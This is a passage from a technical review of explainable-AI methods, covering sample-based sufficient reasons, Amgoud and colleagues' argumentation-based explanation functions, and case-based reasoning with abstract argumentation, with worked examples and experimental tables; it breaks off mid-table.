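The graphs in the previous section describe a table of data and are built without using a classifier. Sufficient reasons avoid that weakness because the classifier's outputs determine which sets of feature values qualify. If a lender's model refuses every unemployed applicant, whatever else the application contains, then "unemployed" is a sufficient reason for refusal. In 2021 Leila Amgoud, of the French research organisation CNRS, proposed using such reasons as arguments, with attacks between reasons for different classes. Two lenders whose models disagree about a sampled applicant then get different graphs.

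### All inputs or only a sample

Call a complete input, with one value for every feature, an instance, and write κ(x) for the class that the classifier gives to instance x. A set E of feature values is a sufficient reason for κ(x) when three conditions hold:

- E is part of x;
- κ(y) = κ(x) for every possible input y that contains E;
- no smaller subset of E satisfies the second condition.

A set that meets the first two conditions is a weak reason. It guarantees the class but may include feature values that make no difference.

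The second condition takes a lot of computation to check. With 30 yes-or-no features there are about a billion possible inputs, and a reason that names three feature values matches 2²⁷ of them, about 134 million. Cooper and Amgoud point out in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* that the only way to confirm a reason for a black box, meaning a classifier that one can query but not realistically write down as a formula, is to try all the matching inputs. Even when the formula is known, testing a weak reason is co-NP-complete in general. A single counterexample refutes the reason, but an efficient way of confirming reasons for every such classifier would imply P = NP.

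The usual remedy is to replace "every possible input" with "every input in a sample". The sample can be the training data or a set of generated inputs, as long as the classifier has labelled them. With m instances and n features, testing a weak reason takes time proportional to mn. An algorithm can find a minimal one by starting with the whole instance and trying to drop each feature value in turn. It makes a deletion permanent if no sampled instance of another class matches the remaining values. This takes time proportional to mn² and doesn't require access to the classifier's internals.

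A reason computed from a sample may hold only because the sample contains no counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud consider a classifier that returns 1 when f1 and f2 are both 1, or when f3 and f4 are both 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the sufficient reasons over all inputs are {f1 = 1, f2 = 1} and {f3 = 1, f4 = 1}. Their sample of six inputs instead gives {f3 = 1, f4 = 1} and {f1 = 1}. The reason {f1 = 1} is false, since the classifier returns 0 for (1, 0, 0, 0), but it holds in the sample because no sampled input combines f1 = 1 with f2 = 0. Every true reason contains some sample-based reason for the same instance, so sampling tends to produce explanations that are too short.

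Popular tools such as Anchors can also produce rules that have exceptions. Anchors generates variations of an instance and looks for a short rule that predicts the class with high precision. In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) trained a random forest on nine instances and asked Anchors to explain one of them. The rule also matched another of the nine, which had the opposite class. A sample-based sufficient reason at least has no exceptions within its own sample.

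### The cautious function of 2021

In *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions*, Amgoud (2021) traced the errors of Anchors and LIME to their use of a partial sample, and proposed an argumentation-based function that discards conflicting reasons. Her lecture slides from the same year, *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers*, illustrate the function with a classifier that predicts whether someone will go hiking from four yes-or-no features: vacation, concert, meeting and exhibition. In a sample of seven people, three are on vacation and have no meeting, and the classifier predicts that they will hike. The other four have a meeting and no vacation, and it predicts that they won't.

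Five minimal reasons fit this sample. "Vacation" and "no meeting" each suffice for hiking. "No vacation", "meeting", and "concert and no exhibition" each suffice for not hiking. The last of these fits because only one sampled person matches it. But someone outside the sample could have neither a vacation nor a meeting, and so match a reason for each class. The classifier gives that person only one class, so at least one of the two reasons is false.

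Amgoud treats each reason as an argument. Two arguments attack each other when they support different classes and a single input could match both. She then keeps only the arguments that belong to every maximal conflict-free set. Because every attack is mutual, these are exactly the unattacked arguments, which also form the grounded extension.

In the hiking example, each of the five arguments has an attacker, no argument belongs to all four maximal sets, and the cautious function explains none of the seven predictions. Yet two of the four sets could each explain all seven. One contains "vacation" and "no vacation", and the other contains "meeting" and "no meeting". The sample isn't enough to determine which feature the classifier uses, and the function returns no arguments instead of selecting one of these sets.

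More data can also remove a reason. Suppose an eighth person is on vacation, has a concert but no meeting or exhibition, and gets the prediction "hike". "Concert and no exhibition" is then no longer a reason for not hiking. Amgoud calls such explanation functions non-monotonic, by analogy with reasoning in which new information can overturn old conclusions.

### Success and coherence

An empty answer is a serious defect in an explanation method, especially where people have a right to an explanation. In 2023, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, asked whether any function could do better. They considered functions that give each sampled instance some of its minimal sample-based reasons, and they compared two properties:

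- Success: every instance in the sample gets at least one reason.
- Coherence: if two instances have different classes, no possible input matches both a reason given for one and a reason given for the other.

Suppose a lender tells one applicant that being 45 or younger was enough for acceptance, and tells another that earning 50,000 or less was enough for refusal. A 30-year-old who earns 40,000 should then be both accepted and refused. Cooper and Amgoud give a similar example with animals. If a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, then a platypus, which does both, has to be both a mammal and not a mammal.

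Reasons computed over all possible inputs are always coherent. If an input matched reasons for two classes, the classifier would have to give it both. On a sample that argument fails, because the input that matches both reasons may be missing. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no function of the kind they consider can guarantee both success and coherence. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, give a proof that needs only three instances:

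| Instance | f1 | f2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The only minimal reason for x1 is f2 = 1, because x3 also has f1 = 0 and belongs to another class. The only minimal reason for x2 is f1 = 1, because x3 also has f2 = 0. To satisfy success, the function must return both reasons. But the unsampled input (1, 1) matches both, which violates coherence.

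The same clash can arise with only two classes, though the example is longer. Suppose there are three features, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have class 0, and (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) have class 1. The only minimal reason for (0, 1, 0) is f2 = 1, and the only one for (1, 0, 1) is f1 = 1, so the two reasons clash as before.

The theorem rules out a function that works on every sample, but a function may still work on some samples. In the hiking example, a function that used only "vacation" and "no vacation" would be coherent and would explain everyone.

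### Seven instances, eight arguments, nine extensions

Since no function can guarantee both properties, the 2023 paper offers a family of functions and lets the user choose what to give up. In this family, an argument is a pair ⟨L, c⟩, where L is a minimal set of feature values that occurs in the sample only with class c. Arguments belong to classes rather than to instances, so one argument can explain several instances. Two arguments attack each other under the same condition as in the 2021 paper.

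The paper's running example has four yes-or-no features, three classes and seven of the sixteen possible inputs:

| Class | Instances, with their values for (f0, f1, f2, f3) |
|---|---|
| c0 | I3 = (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| c1 | I1 = (0, 0, 1, 0), I2 = (0, 0, 1, 1), I5 = (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| c2 | I4 = (0, 1, 0, 1), I6 = (1, 1, 0, 1), I7 = (1, 1, 1, 0) |

These seven instances produce eight arguments:

| Argument | Feature values | Class | Explains | Attacks |
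|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | f2 = 0, f3 = 0 | c0 | I3 | a4, a6 |
| a2 | f0 = 0, f1 = 1, f3 = 0 | c0 | I3 | a5, a8 |
| a3 | f2 = 1, f3 = 1 | c1 | I2, I5 | a6 |
| a4 | f1 = 0 | c1 | I1, I2 | a1, a6, a7 |
| a5 | f0 = 0, f2 = 1 | c1 | I1, I2, I5 | a2, a8 |
| a6 | f0 = 1 | c2 | I6, I7 | a1, a3, a4 |
| a7 | f2 = 0, f3 = 1 | c2 | I4, I6 | a4 |
| a8 | f1 = 1, f2 = 1, f3 = 0 | c2 | I7 | a2, a5 |

Amgoud and colleagues evaluate the graph with stable semantics. (Because every attack runs both ways, preferred semantics would select the same sets, which are simply the maximal conflict-free ones.) The graph falls into two unconnected parts. In one, a2, a5 and a8 all attack one another, since the unsampled input (0, 1, 1, 0) matches all three and each assigns it a different class. A stable extension contains exactly one of them. The other part allows three choices: {a1, a3, a7}, {a3, a4} or {a6, a7}. Three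 choices in each part give nine stable extensions:

| Extension | Arguments | Instances explained | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | a1, a2, a3, a7 | I2, I3, I4, I5, I6 | c0, c1, c2 |
| E2 | a1, a3, a5, a7 | I1, I2, I3, I4, I5, I6 | c0, c1, c2 |
| E3 | a1, a3, a7, a8 | I2, I3, I4, I5, I6, I7 | c0, c1, c2 |
| E4 | a2, a3, a4 | I1, I2, I3, I5 | c0, c1 |
| E5 | a3, a4, a5 | I1, I2, I5 | c1 |
| E6 | a3, a4, a8 | I1, I2, I5, I7 | c1, c2 |
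| E7 | a2, a6, a7 | I3, I4, I6, I7 | c0, c2 |
| E8 | a5, a6, a7 | I1, I2, I4, I5, I6, I7 | c1, c2 |
| E9 | a6, a7, a8 | I4, I6, I7 | c2 |

No extension explains all seven instances. Any coherent choice of arguments is conflict-free and therefore contained in one of the nine extensions, so a coherent function can explain at most six of the instances here.

### Selection functions and inference rules

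Two further settings determine how the extensions become explanations. A selection function keeps some of the extensions, and an inference rule accepts arguments from those that remain. The universal rule accepts the arguments found in every remaining extension (sceptical acceptance), and the existential rule accepts those found in at least one (credulous acceptance). The explanations for an instance are all the accepted reasons that it matches.

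Under the universal rule, the seven selection functions give these results:

| Selection function | Which extensions it keeps | Kept here | Accepted | Instances explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | all | E1 to E9 | none | none |
| Card | those with the most arguments | E1, E2, E3 | a1, a3, a7 | I2, I3, I4, I5, I6 |
| Incl-i | those whose set of explained instances no other extension strictly contains | E2, E3, E8 | a7 | I4, I6 |
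| Card-i | those that explain the most instances | E2, E3, E8 | a7 | I4, I6 |
| Incl-c | those whose set of classes no other extension strictly contains | E1, E2, E3 | a1, a3, a7 | I2, I3, I4, I5, I6 |
| Card-c | those that cover the most classes | E1, E2, E3 | a1, a3, a7 | I2, I3, I4, I5, I6 |
| Mix | Card-i, then Card-c on what remains | E2, E3 | a1, a3, a7 | I2, I3, I4, I5, I6 |

Max with the universal rule is the cautious function of 2021, and it again explains no instances. Choosing extensions for their coverage doesn't guarantee coverage in the result. Card-i keeps three extensions that each explain six instances, but they share only the argument a7, so Card-i explains two. Mix drops E8, which has no argument for c0, and explains five. Using E2 alone would explain six, but would mean preferring it to E3 without any evidence.

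Amgoud and colleagues call Card less interesting than Mix and Card-c. They say that the arguments in E1 all favour c0, so instances of class c1 go unexplained. But their own table of results shows that E1 also contains a3, which supports c1, and a7, which supports c2, and that Card explains I2 and I5, both of class c1. On this sample, Card gives the same explanations as Mix. The general worry is fair, because the largest extension could consist of arguments for a single class, but this example doesn't illustrate it.

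The existential rule explains more instances than the universal rule but loses coherence. Combined with Max, it returns every minimal reason in the sample, so it always succeeds. Combined with Card, it happens to explain all seven instances here, but it accepts a2, a5 and a8 together, which assign three classes to the same input. Incl-i also guarantees success under the existential rule, although the paper states that only Max does. Every instance has a reason that belongs to some extension, and if Incl-i discards that extension, it keeps another that explains the same instances and more. This correction makes little practical difference, because the existential rule still gives up coherence, which is why the paper recommends the universal rule.

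### Coherent reasons can be false

Amgoud and colleagues prove that the universal functions guarantee coherent explanations, though they often describe the guarantee as one of correctness. Coherence is weaker because it rules out only clashing reasons, at least one of which must be false, and reasons that never clash may also be false.

An earlier example in the paper shows this. It adds an eighth input, I8 = (1, 1, 0, 0), and assumes that the classifier gives it class c1. I8 has f2 = 0 and f3 = 0, which is the reason in a1 for class c0. Card and Mix accept a1 and use it to explain I3. Anyone who relied on that explanation would wrongly expect c0 for I8. I8 also has f0 = 1, so it refutes a6, which supports c2. The arguments a1 and a6 attack each other, but both are false here.

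A reason can be false even if nothing attacks it. The 2024 study includes a classifier that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. Suppose the sample contains only (0, 0), with class 0, and (0, 1), with class 1. The minimal reasons are f2 = 0 for class 0 and f2 = 1 for class 1. No input can match both, so neither argument has an attacker, and the cautious function accepts both. But the classifier returns 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1), so both reasons are false.

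### What the experiments measured

Amgoud and colleagues ran two experiments on five datasets: Titanic, diabetes, lending, and shortened versions of two known as adult and recidivism. For each one they built the whole input space, shuffled it, and generated arguments from a growing share of it. They then counted the arguments that nothing attacked, as a percentage of all arguments:

| Dataset | 25% of inputs sampled | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% | 100% |
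|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.00 | 0.52 | 7.78 | 27.36 | 50.48 | 100 |
| Diabetes | 0.01 | 1.01 | 13.18 | 37.60 | 60.36 | 100 |
| Lending | 0.02 | 0.85 | 13.76 | 41.51 | 66.66 | 100 |
| Titanic | 0.00 | 3.48 | 16.39 | 32.63 | 50.74 | 100 |
| Recidivism | 0.00 | 0.04 | 2.84 | 16.03 | 38.96 | 100 |

The figures stay low even when the sample is large because an attack needs only one unsampled input that matches both arguments. When the sample contained half of all possible inputs, at least 96% of the arguments in every dataset still had an attacker. Real datasets usually cover far less than half of the possible inputs.

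The paper treats the percentages as the proportion of correct explanations, but the table measures freedom from conflict, since an argument with no attacker can be false and one of two arguments that attack each other may be true. The table may also exaggerate the conflict that matters in practice because, as the paper notes, real inputs may occupy a small part of the input space, and many attacks could depend on combinations that never occur. Cooper and Amgoud's constraints, such as "men cannot be pregnant", would remove such attacks, but someone has to know the constraints and write them down.

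The other experiment counted how many instances each coherent function could explain, again as a percentage:

| Function, with the universal rule | Adult | Diabetes | Titanic | Recidivism | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card-c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card | 40 | 60 | 43 | 48 | 48 |
| Card-i | 14 | 36 | 81 | 96 | 42 |

The cautious function explained no instances in any dataset, so the newer functions are a clear improvement. Card-c failed because it prefers extensions that cover more classes, which rules out few extensions when every dataset has only two classes. Card and Card-i each did better on some datasets, so neither is a safe default. Card-i explained 96% of the recidivism instances but only 14% of the adult ones.

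These percentages include every explanation, whether true or false. Amgoud and colleagues had built each input space in full, so they could have tested the accepted reasons against it, but they report no such test. Many of the explanations could therefore be false even when the explanation rate is 96%.

### Giving up minimality

The theorem of 2023 assumes that every reason is minimal. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui dropped that assumption in 2024 and found functions that always succeed and are always coherent. They reached them by way of ten axioms, each a property that one might want an explanation function to have:

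| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Each explanation is part of the instance it explains. |
| Validity | No sampled instance of another class matches the explanation. |
| Success | Every sampled instance gets an explanation. |
| Coherence | No possible input matches explanations of different classes. |
| Irreducibility | Dropping any feature value would admit a sampled instance of another class. |
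| Strong irreducibility | Dropping any feature value would admit some possible input of another class. |
| Completeness | The function returns every part of the instance that is sufficient within the sample. |
| Strong completeness | The function returns every part of the instance that is sufficient over all inputs. |
| Monotonicity | Enlarging the sample never removes an explanation. |
| Counter-monotonicity | Enlarging the sample never adds one. |

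Given feasibility and validity, there are exactly five minimal sets of incompatible axioms. Irreducibility appears in three of them and its strong version in a fourth, so requiring short explanations causes most of the conflicts. Feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility are incompatible, by the three-instance proof above. Irreducibility and success are also incompatible with monotonicity, because a later instance may refute a reason that was minimal for a small sample.

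Without irreducibility, the three-instance sample is easy to handle. We can keep {f2 = 1} as the reason for x1 and lengthen the reason for x2 from {f1 = 1} to {f1 = 1, f2 = 0}. No input then matches both reasons, and x3 can have its full description, {f1 = 0, f2 = 0}. These three reasons form what the authors call an envelope, a coherent set of weak reasons that includes at least one for every sampled instance. They prove that a function satisfies feasibility, success and coherence exactly when it returns an envelope.

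An envelope always exists, because the sample itself is one. Two different instances differ in some feature, so no input can match both. The function that explains each instance by listing all of its feature values is therefore coherent and always succeeds, though the user learns nothing new from it. It also keeps every explanation when the sample grows.

The irrefutable explainer returns every weak reason that doesn't clash with any weak reason for another class. It applies the cautious rule of 2021 to a longer list of arguments. The cautious function can return nothing, because every minimal reason may have an attacker, but the irrefutable explainer always returns at least one reason, because nothing can attack the full description of a sampled instance. Testing whether a reason is irrefutable takes time proportional to at most m²n².

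On the seven-instance sample, the irrefutable explainer gives every instance a reason, including I1 and I7, which Card and Mix leave unexplained. The shortest irrefutable reason for I1 is {f0 = 0, f1 = 0, f2 = 1}, and for I4 and I6 it is {f1 = 1, f2 = 0, f3 = 1}. I2 and I5 also need three feature values, while I3 and I7 need all four. These reasons are long because each of the nine unsampled inputs matches minimal reasons for at least two classes, and an irrefutable reason can't match any of those inputs.

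Longer reasons are a serious drawback when there are more features. In a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes, "gives milk" is enough to classify an antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" is enough to classify a crow as a bird. The two reasons are incoherent, although no animal in the data both gives milk and has feathers. An irrefutable reason for the antelope lists 14 of the 16 features, including that it has four legs, has a tail and is not venomous. Dropping any of the 14 makes the reason refutable.

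A surrogate classifier yields shorter reasons. One trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, until it agrees with the original classifier on every sampled instance, and then computes reasons for the tree's decisions over all possible inputs. These reasons are coherent because they describe a single classifier. For the zoo data, a standard tree-learning algorithm splits on milk first, so the antelope's reason is "gives milk" and the crow's is "no milk, has feathers".

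The saving depends on guessing how the original classifier behaves outside the sample, where the tree may disagree with it on any input. The paper acknowledges that the choice of surrogate is essentially arbitrary. In the hiking example, a tree that tests for vacation and a tree that tests for meetings both classify all seven people correctly but give different explanations. The paper also proves that, for every envelope, some classifier agrees with the original on the sample and makes all the reasons in the envelope true. Coherent explanations therefore describe at least one classifier that could have produced the observed outputs, but not necessarily the original.

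The paper proposes giving up minimality because lawmakers increasingly require explanations, which favours success, and because people need explanations free of error, which favours coherence. The second reason overstates what coherence provides, since coherent explanations can still contain errors. In the two-instance sample above, f2 = 0 is an irrefutable reason but is false. The zoo example also suggests that a list of 14 features may satisfy a legal duty to explain without helping the person who receives it.

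A reason can also stop being irrefutable when new data give no evidence against it. Suppose (0, 0) has class 0 and (1, 0) has class 1, so that f1 = 0 is an irrefutable reason for the first instance. Adding (1, 1) with class 1, as expected if f1 alone decides the class, makes f2 = 1 a reason for class 1. The unsampled input (0, 1) matches both f2 = 1 and f1 = 0, so f1 = 0 is no longer irrefutable, although every instance in the sample is still consistent with it.

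Amgoud and Cooper have since applied the same approach to counterfactuals, which explain how a decision could have been different. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses nine axioms to distinguish five types of counterfactual. It considers the whole input space, so gaps in a sample play no part, but success still clashes with other axioms. For example, one might want a part of the input such that any change to exactly those features would alter the class. No such part exists in the paper's example, where on a freezing day a classifier suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading.

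### Reasons that new data cannot overturn

In the 2024 study, only one sample-based function satisfied monotonicity while explaining every instance, and it listed every feature value. Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) found less trivial cases in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*. They start from full descriptions of instances and merge reasons that together cover every value of a feature. For example, if "employed, high income" and "unemployed, high income" both guarantee repayment, and employment has no other values, then "high income" guarantees it too.

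Merging provably produces a reason exactly when every possible input that matches the reason is already in the sample with the right class. These are also the only sample-based reasons that remain valid however the sample is enlarged, and the only ones that hold for every classifier consistent with the data. One can test a reason by comparing the number of sampled instances of the right class that match it with the number of possible inputs that match it. All the irrefutable reasons in the seven-instance example pass this test. For instance, {f0 = 0, f1 = 0, f2 = 1} matches only I1 and I2, and both have class c1.

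Guaranteeing a short reason also takes a large sample, because a reason that leaves out k yes-or-no features matches 2ᵏ inputs, and the sample must contain all of them. The zoo data have 59 distinct rows out of 196,608 possible inputs, and the shortest guaranteed reason for any animal has 14 of the 16 features. In a chess dataset with 3,196 positions, the shortest has 31 of the 36 features. The reasons are short only in a dataset of cars that contains all 1,728 possible inputs, where the shortest for each car averages 2.1 of the six features.

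Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues instead look for the shortest reasons that have no exceptions in the sample. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, but their search method came close, averaging 2.48 features against an optimum of 2.36 in tests on 35 datasets. A person can read a reason of that length quickly, but a single new input may refute it.

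## Past cases as arguments

Case-based reasoning settles a new problem by comparing it with past ones. It allows exceptions more readily than sufficient reasons do, since a single counterexample refutes a sufficient reason. Suppose one loan applicant with a steady job repaid, and another with a steady job and heavy debts defaulted. Both records stay in use, but the second applies only to new applicants who also have a steady job and heavy debts. Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) turns this idea into a classifier. Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni introduced it in 2016, with legal precedents in mind.

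Arg-XAI and sufficient reasons explain decisions made by a separate model. In AA-CBR, the grounded extension determines the decision, so there is no separate model for the explanation to misrepresent.

### How the graph produces a prediction

AA-CBR starts from a casebase, a finite set of past cases that each have some features and one of two labels. The designer picks one label as the default and adds a default case, which has that label and no features. Like the presumption of innocence, the default label stands unless a relevant case overturns it. The cases become arguments, and so does the new input, N, which has features but no label.

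A past case x attacks a past case y (either of which may be the default case) when three conditions hold:

- x and y have different labels;
- x is more specific, meaning that it has every feature of y and at least one more;
- no case with x's label lies between them, more specific than y and less specific than x.

The new input N attacks every past case that has a feature N lacks, since such a case is irrelevant to it. Nothing attacks N. The classifier computes the grounded extension and returns the default label if the default case is in it, and the other label otherwise. According to *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024), computing the attacks among n past cases takes time proportional to at most n³. The classifier does this only once, and each new input then adds at most n attacks.

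*Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni, 2025) gives a small example about diets. The features are eating five fruits a day, exceeding the recommended calories, drinking at least eight cups of water and often eating high-fat food.

| Case | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| C0 (default) | none | unhealthy |
| C1 | fruit | healthy |
| C2 | fruit, calories, water | healthy |
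| C3 | fruit, calories | unhealthy |
| C4 | fruit, calories, fat | unhealthy |

The three attacks are C1 on C0, C3 on C1, and C2 on C3. C2 does not attack C0, because C1 lies between them and has the same label as C2. Similarly, C4 does not attack C1, because C3 lies between them and has the same label as C4.

The first new patient has all four features, so every past case is relevant and N attacks nothing. A second patient has the same features except for the water, so N attacks C2.

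| Round | Newly accepted, first patient | Newly accepted, second patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N, C2, C4 (no attackers) | N, C4 (no attackers) |
| 2 | C1 (C2 attacks its attacker, C3) | C3 (N attacks its attacker, C2) |
| 3 | none | C0 (C3 attacks its attacker, C1) |
| 4 | – | none |
| Rejected | C0, C3 | C1, C2 |
| Prediction | healthy | unhealthy |

The explanation for the second patient is that eating fruit suggests a healthy diet, but excess calories override that, and the exception for people who drink a lot of water doesn't apply.

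The accepted set itself would be a poor explanation. For the first patient, it includes C4, which has the opposite label to the prediction and no effect on the outcome. An explanation needs only the part of the graph that leads to the default case. The literature usually presents this part as a dispute tree.

### Why the graph has no cycles

If no two cases have the same features and different labels, every attack between past cases runs from a more specific case to a less specific one. Each attack in a chain therefore leads to a case with fewer features, so the chain can't return to its starting point. N can't be part of a cycle either, because nothing attacks it.

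Like the small Titanic graphs, these graphs have no cycles, so all four semantics agree, and replacing the grounded rule would not change the predictions or explanations. No argument is undecided, so whenever the classifier rejects the default, some accepted case attacks it.

Real records often contain contradictory cases, because someone made an error or because the table omits the feature that distinguished two people. AA-CBR makes such cases attack each other. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, illustrate this with a toy legal system whose default is "not guilty". The casebase has two homicide cases with the same features, one ending in conviction and the other in acquittal. The conviction attacks both the default and the acquittal, and the acquittal attacks the conviction. For a new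 homicide case, N, the grounded extension contains only N. The default case is undecided and therefore not in the extension, so the classifier returns "guilty" without accepting any case for guilt.

This verdict results only from the contradiction between the two cases. If the default were "guilty", the same cases would lead to an acquittal. The choice of semantics also now matters, because the graph has two preferred extensions, one containing the conviction and the other containing both the acquittal and the default.

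Paulino-Passos and Toni address this with a cumulative version of AA-CBR. It starts with the least specific cases and adds a case only if the graph built so far predicts the wrong label for it. Because that graph gives each set of features exactly one label, it mislabels exactly one of two contradictory cases, and only that case is added. In the homicide example, the graph already predicts "not guilty", so the method adds the conviction and leaves out the acquittal. The final prediction is still "guilty", but now an accepted case attacks the default.

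Paulino-Passos and Toni call this noise tolerance. It ensures that every rejection of the default is supported by an accepted case, but it offers little protection against wrong labels. A casebase is a set, so 99 acquittals and one mistaken conviction with the same features become one acquittal and one conviction, and the algorithm would keep the conviction.

### What a faithful explanation can still get wrong

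An AA-CBR explanation is faithful by construction because it is part of the computation that produced the prediction. The prediction may still be unreasonable, in which case the explanation accurately describes the unreasonable steps that led to it.

Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, use a casebase of two credit-card applications. The bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and an insufficient income but a long, stable employment record. Suppose a new applicant has a limited credit history, a long employment record and a good income. This applicant is better placed than the one the bank approved, but AA-CBR treats the approval as irrelevant because the new applicant lacks the feature "insufficient income". Only the rejection remains,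 so AA-CBR rejects the new applicant whichever label is the default.

This happens because AA-CBR has no information about which label a feature favours. Paulino-Passos and Toni had the same problem with 32 American trade-secret cases, in which each factor favours either the plaintiff or the defendant. They added copies of each case with the losing side's factors removed in every combination. In the bank example, this would add an approval for someone with a limited credit history and long employment, and the new applicant would be accepted. However, each additional factor on the losing side doubles the number of copies, and someone has to know in advance which side each factor favours.

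### Data-empowered argumentation

*Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions* (Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) generalises AA-CBR and tests it on several kinds of data. The generalised method, DEAr, can use any partial order in place of "has all the same features and more". It also first reduces the raw data to a manageable set of features. For mushrooms, a small neural network selected 22 of 126 yes-or-no features. For film and product reviews, a random forest selected the most useful words.

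The table gives accuracy for the image datasets and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the others:

| Data | Task | DEAr | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, 6,000 training examples | edible or poisonous | 0.976 | 0.762 |
| CelebA, photographs of celebrities | male or female | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Objects with Attributes, photographs | person or not | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, 1,000 sentences | positive or negative | 0.738 | 0.725 |
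| Amazon, 1,000 sentences | positive or negative | 0.798 | 0.770 |

DEAr was clearly ahead only on mushrooms, and the decision tree baseline looks unreliable there. The tree's score rose to 0.826 when it was trained on 5,000 examples instead of 6,000, although less data should make it worse. On the photographs, DEAr used attributes that people had annotated by hand, such as "wearing lipstick", so the experiment didn't test whether it could work from pixels. The review scores are the best of many configurations.

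Cocarascu and colleagues also chose each default by its effect on performance. Mushrooms are edible by default because that setting scored best, and the best default for reviews was negative on IMDB but positive on Amazon. Every explanation starts from the default, so a reader could easily mistake a tuning choice for a considered presumption. (In a related approach, *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) takes the features for a welfare dataset from the splits of a decision tree.)

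### Preferences between features

Plain AA-CBR treats all features as equally important. In an example from the 2024 paper by Gould and colleagues, a patient exercises and eats well but has an infection. One past patient who exercised and ate well was in good health, and another with an infection was in poor health. The default prediction is poor health. The infection case can't attack the exercise-and-diet case because neither has all of the other's features, so AA-CBR predicts good health despite the infection.

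The preference-based version lets a user rank groups of features. If sleep and infection rank above exercise and diet, the program compares two cases on sleep and infection first, and on exercise and diet only if the cases tie. The infection case now attacks the exercise-and-diet case, and the prediction becomes poor health.

Simply putting this ranking into ordinary AA-CBR creates a new problem. The exercise-and-diet case then counts as lying between the default and the sleep case, and so stops the sleep case from attacking the default. A patient who exercises and sleeps well would get a prediction of poor health, although both features appear only in healthy patients. Gould and colleagues therefore let one case block another's attack only if it is no more specific on any of the groups. They prove that the graph still has no cycles when the casebase has no contradictions. They also prove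 that if all the past cases nearest to the input have the same label, the classifier returns that label. (A nearest case is a relevant one with no more specific relevant case above it.)

One test of preference-based AA-CBR used data from people with brain tumours to predict whether the next scan would show that the disease had progressed. The features recorded changes of at least 50% in physical activity, measured by a wrist sensor, and in answers to questionnaires. Ranking activity above the questionnaires gave an accuracy of 0.78, against 0.72 for both plain AA-CBR and a decision tree. Putting the ranking into plain AA-CBR gave only 0.60. When the models also had the number of earlier progressions, the preference-based method reached 0.80 and the decision tree 0.75.

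This is weak evidence for a medical classifier. The test set had 50 data points, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.72 is three predictions. The 110 data points came from 31 patients, and the paper describes the split only in terms of data points, so some patients may have been in both the training and the test data.

### Cases that play no part in the outcome

In the diet example, C4 attacks nothing. Paulino-Passos and Toni call such a case a spike, meaning that no path of attacks leads from it to the default case. They prove that removing spikes never changes a prediction, so a program can delete them to make the graph easier to read. Their cumulative version never adds spikes.

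The 2025 paper by Gould and colleagues treats spikes as wasted evidence and uses them through a support relation. A case supports a less specific case with the same label if no other case lies between them, so C4 supports C3. Since C3 attacks C1, the program adds an attack from C4 to C1, the "supported attack" that Arg-XAI also uses. For the first patient, round 1 still accepts N, C2 and C4, but round 2 now accepts C0 because C4 attacks C1, its only attacker. The prediction changes from healthy to unhealthy.

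Gould and colleagues prefer the new prediction because the casebase has more evidence for it. That is true only if the default counts as evidence, since the four past cases are evenly split. The nearest cases, C2 and C4, don't favor either prediction, because each has three of the patient's four features and their labels differ. Plain AA-CBR predicts C2's label, while the supported version predicts C4's.

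The supported version provably has no spikes if the default is the least specific case. Every other case attacks or supports one directly below it, and following these links eventually leads to the default. But a case with a path to the default may still have no effect on the prediction. For example, if the casebase contains a single past case, with one feature and the default label, that case supports the default and so is not a spike, but the prediction would be the same without it. The paper reports no experiments on accuracy.

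### From images to cases

*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) applies AA-CBR to images of simple objects such as cubes, spheres and cylinders. A neural network separates each image into objects and predicts their shape, size, colour and material, which become the features. One version counts objects, so an image with two cubes and a cylinder is more specific than one with two cubes.

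Using every training image as an argument would make the graph slow to build and hard to read. De Olim Gaul and colleagues therefore group similar images and use the centre of each group as a case, so an explanation may contain a composite instead of an actual past image. Because AA-CBR handles only two labels, the researchers chain several classifiers, each separating one class from those that remain. An image in a late class therefore needs an explanation from every classifier before it in the chain.

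The test data, CLEVR-Hans, contain a deliberate trap. In the training images, for example, every large cube in the first class is grey, but in the test images it can be any colour. A model that has learned "grey" instead of "large cube" will do worse on the test. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Three classes | Six classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, an ordinary image network | 48.71 | 29.44 |
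| Same object detector, with a neural classifier | 52.97 | 58.33 |
| OC-NAL, which learns argumentation rules | 68.76 | 15.75 |
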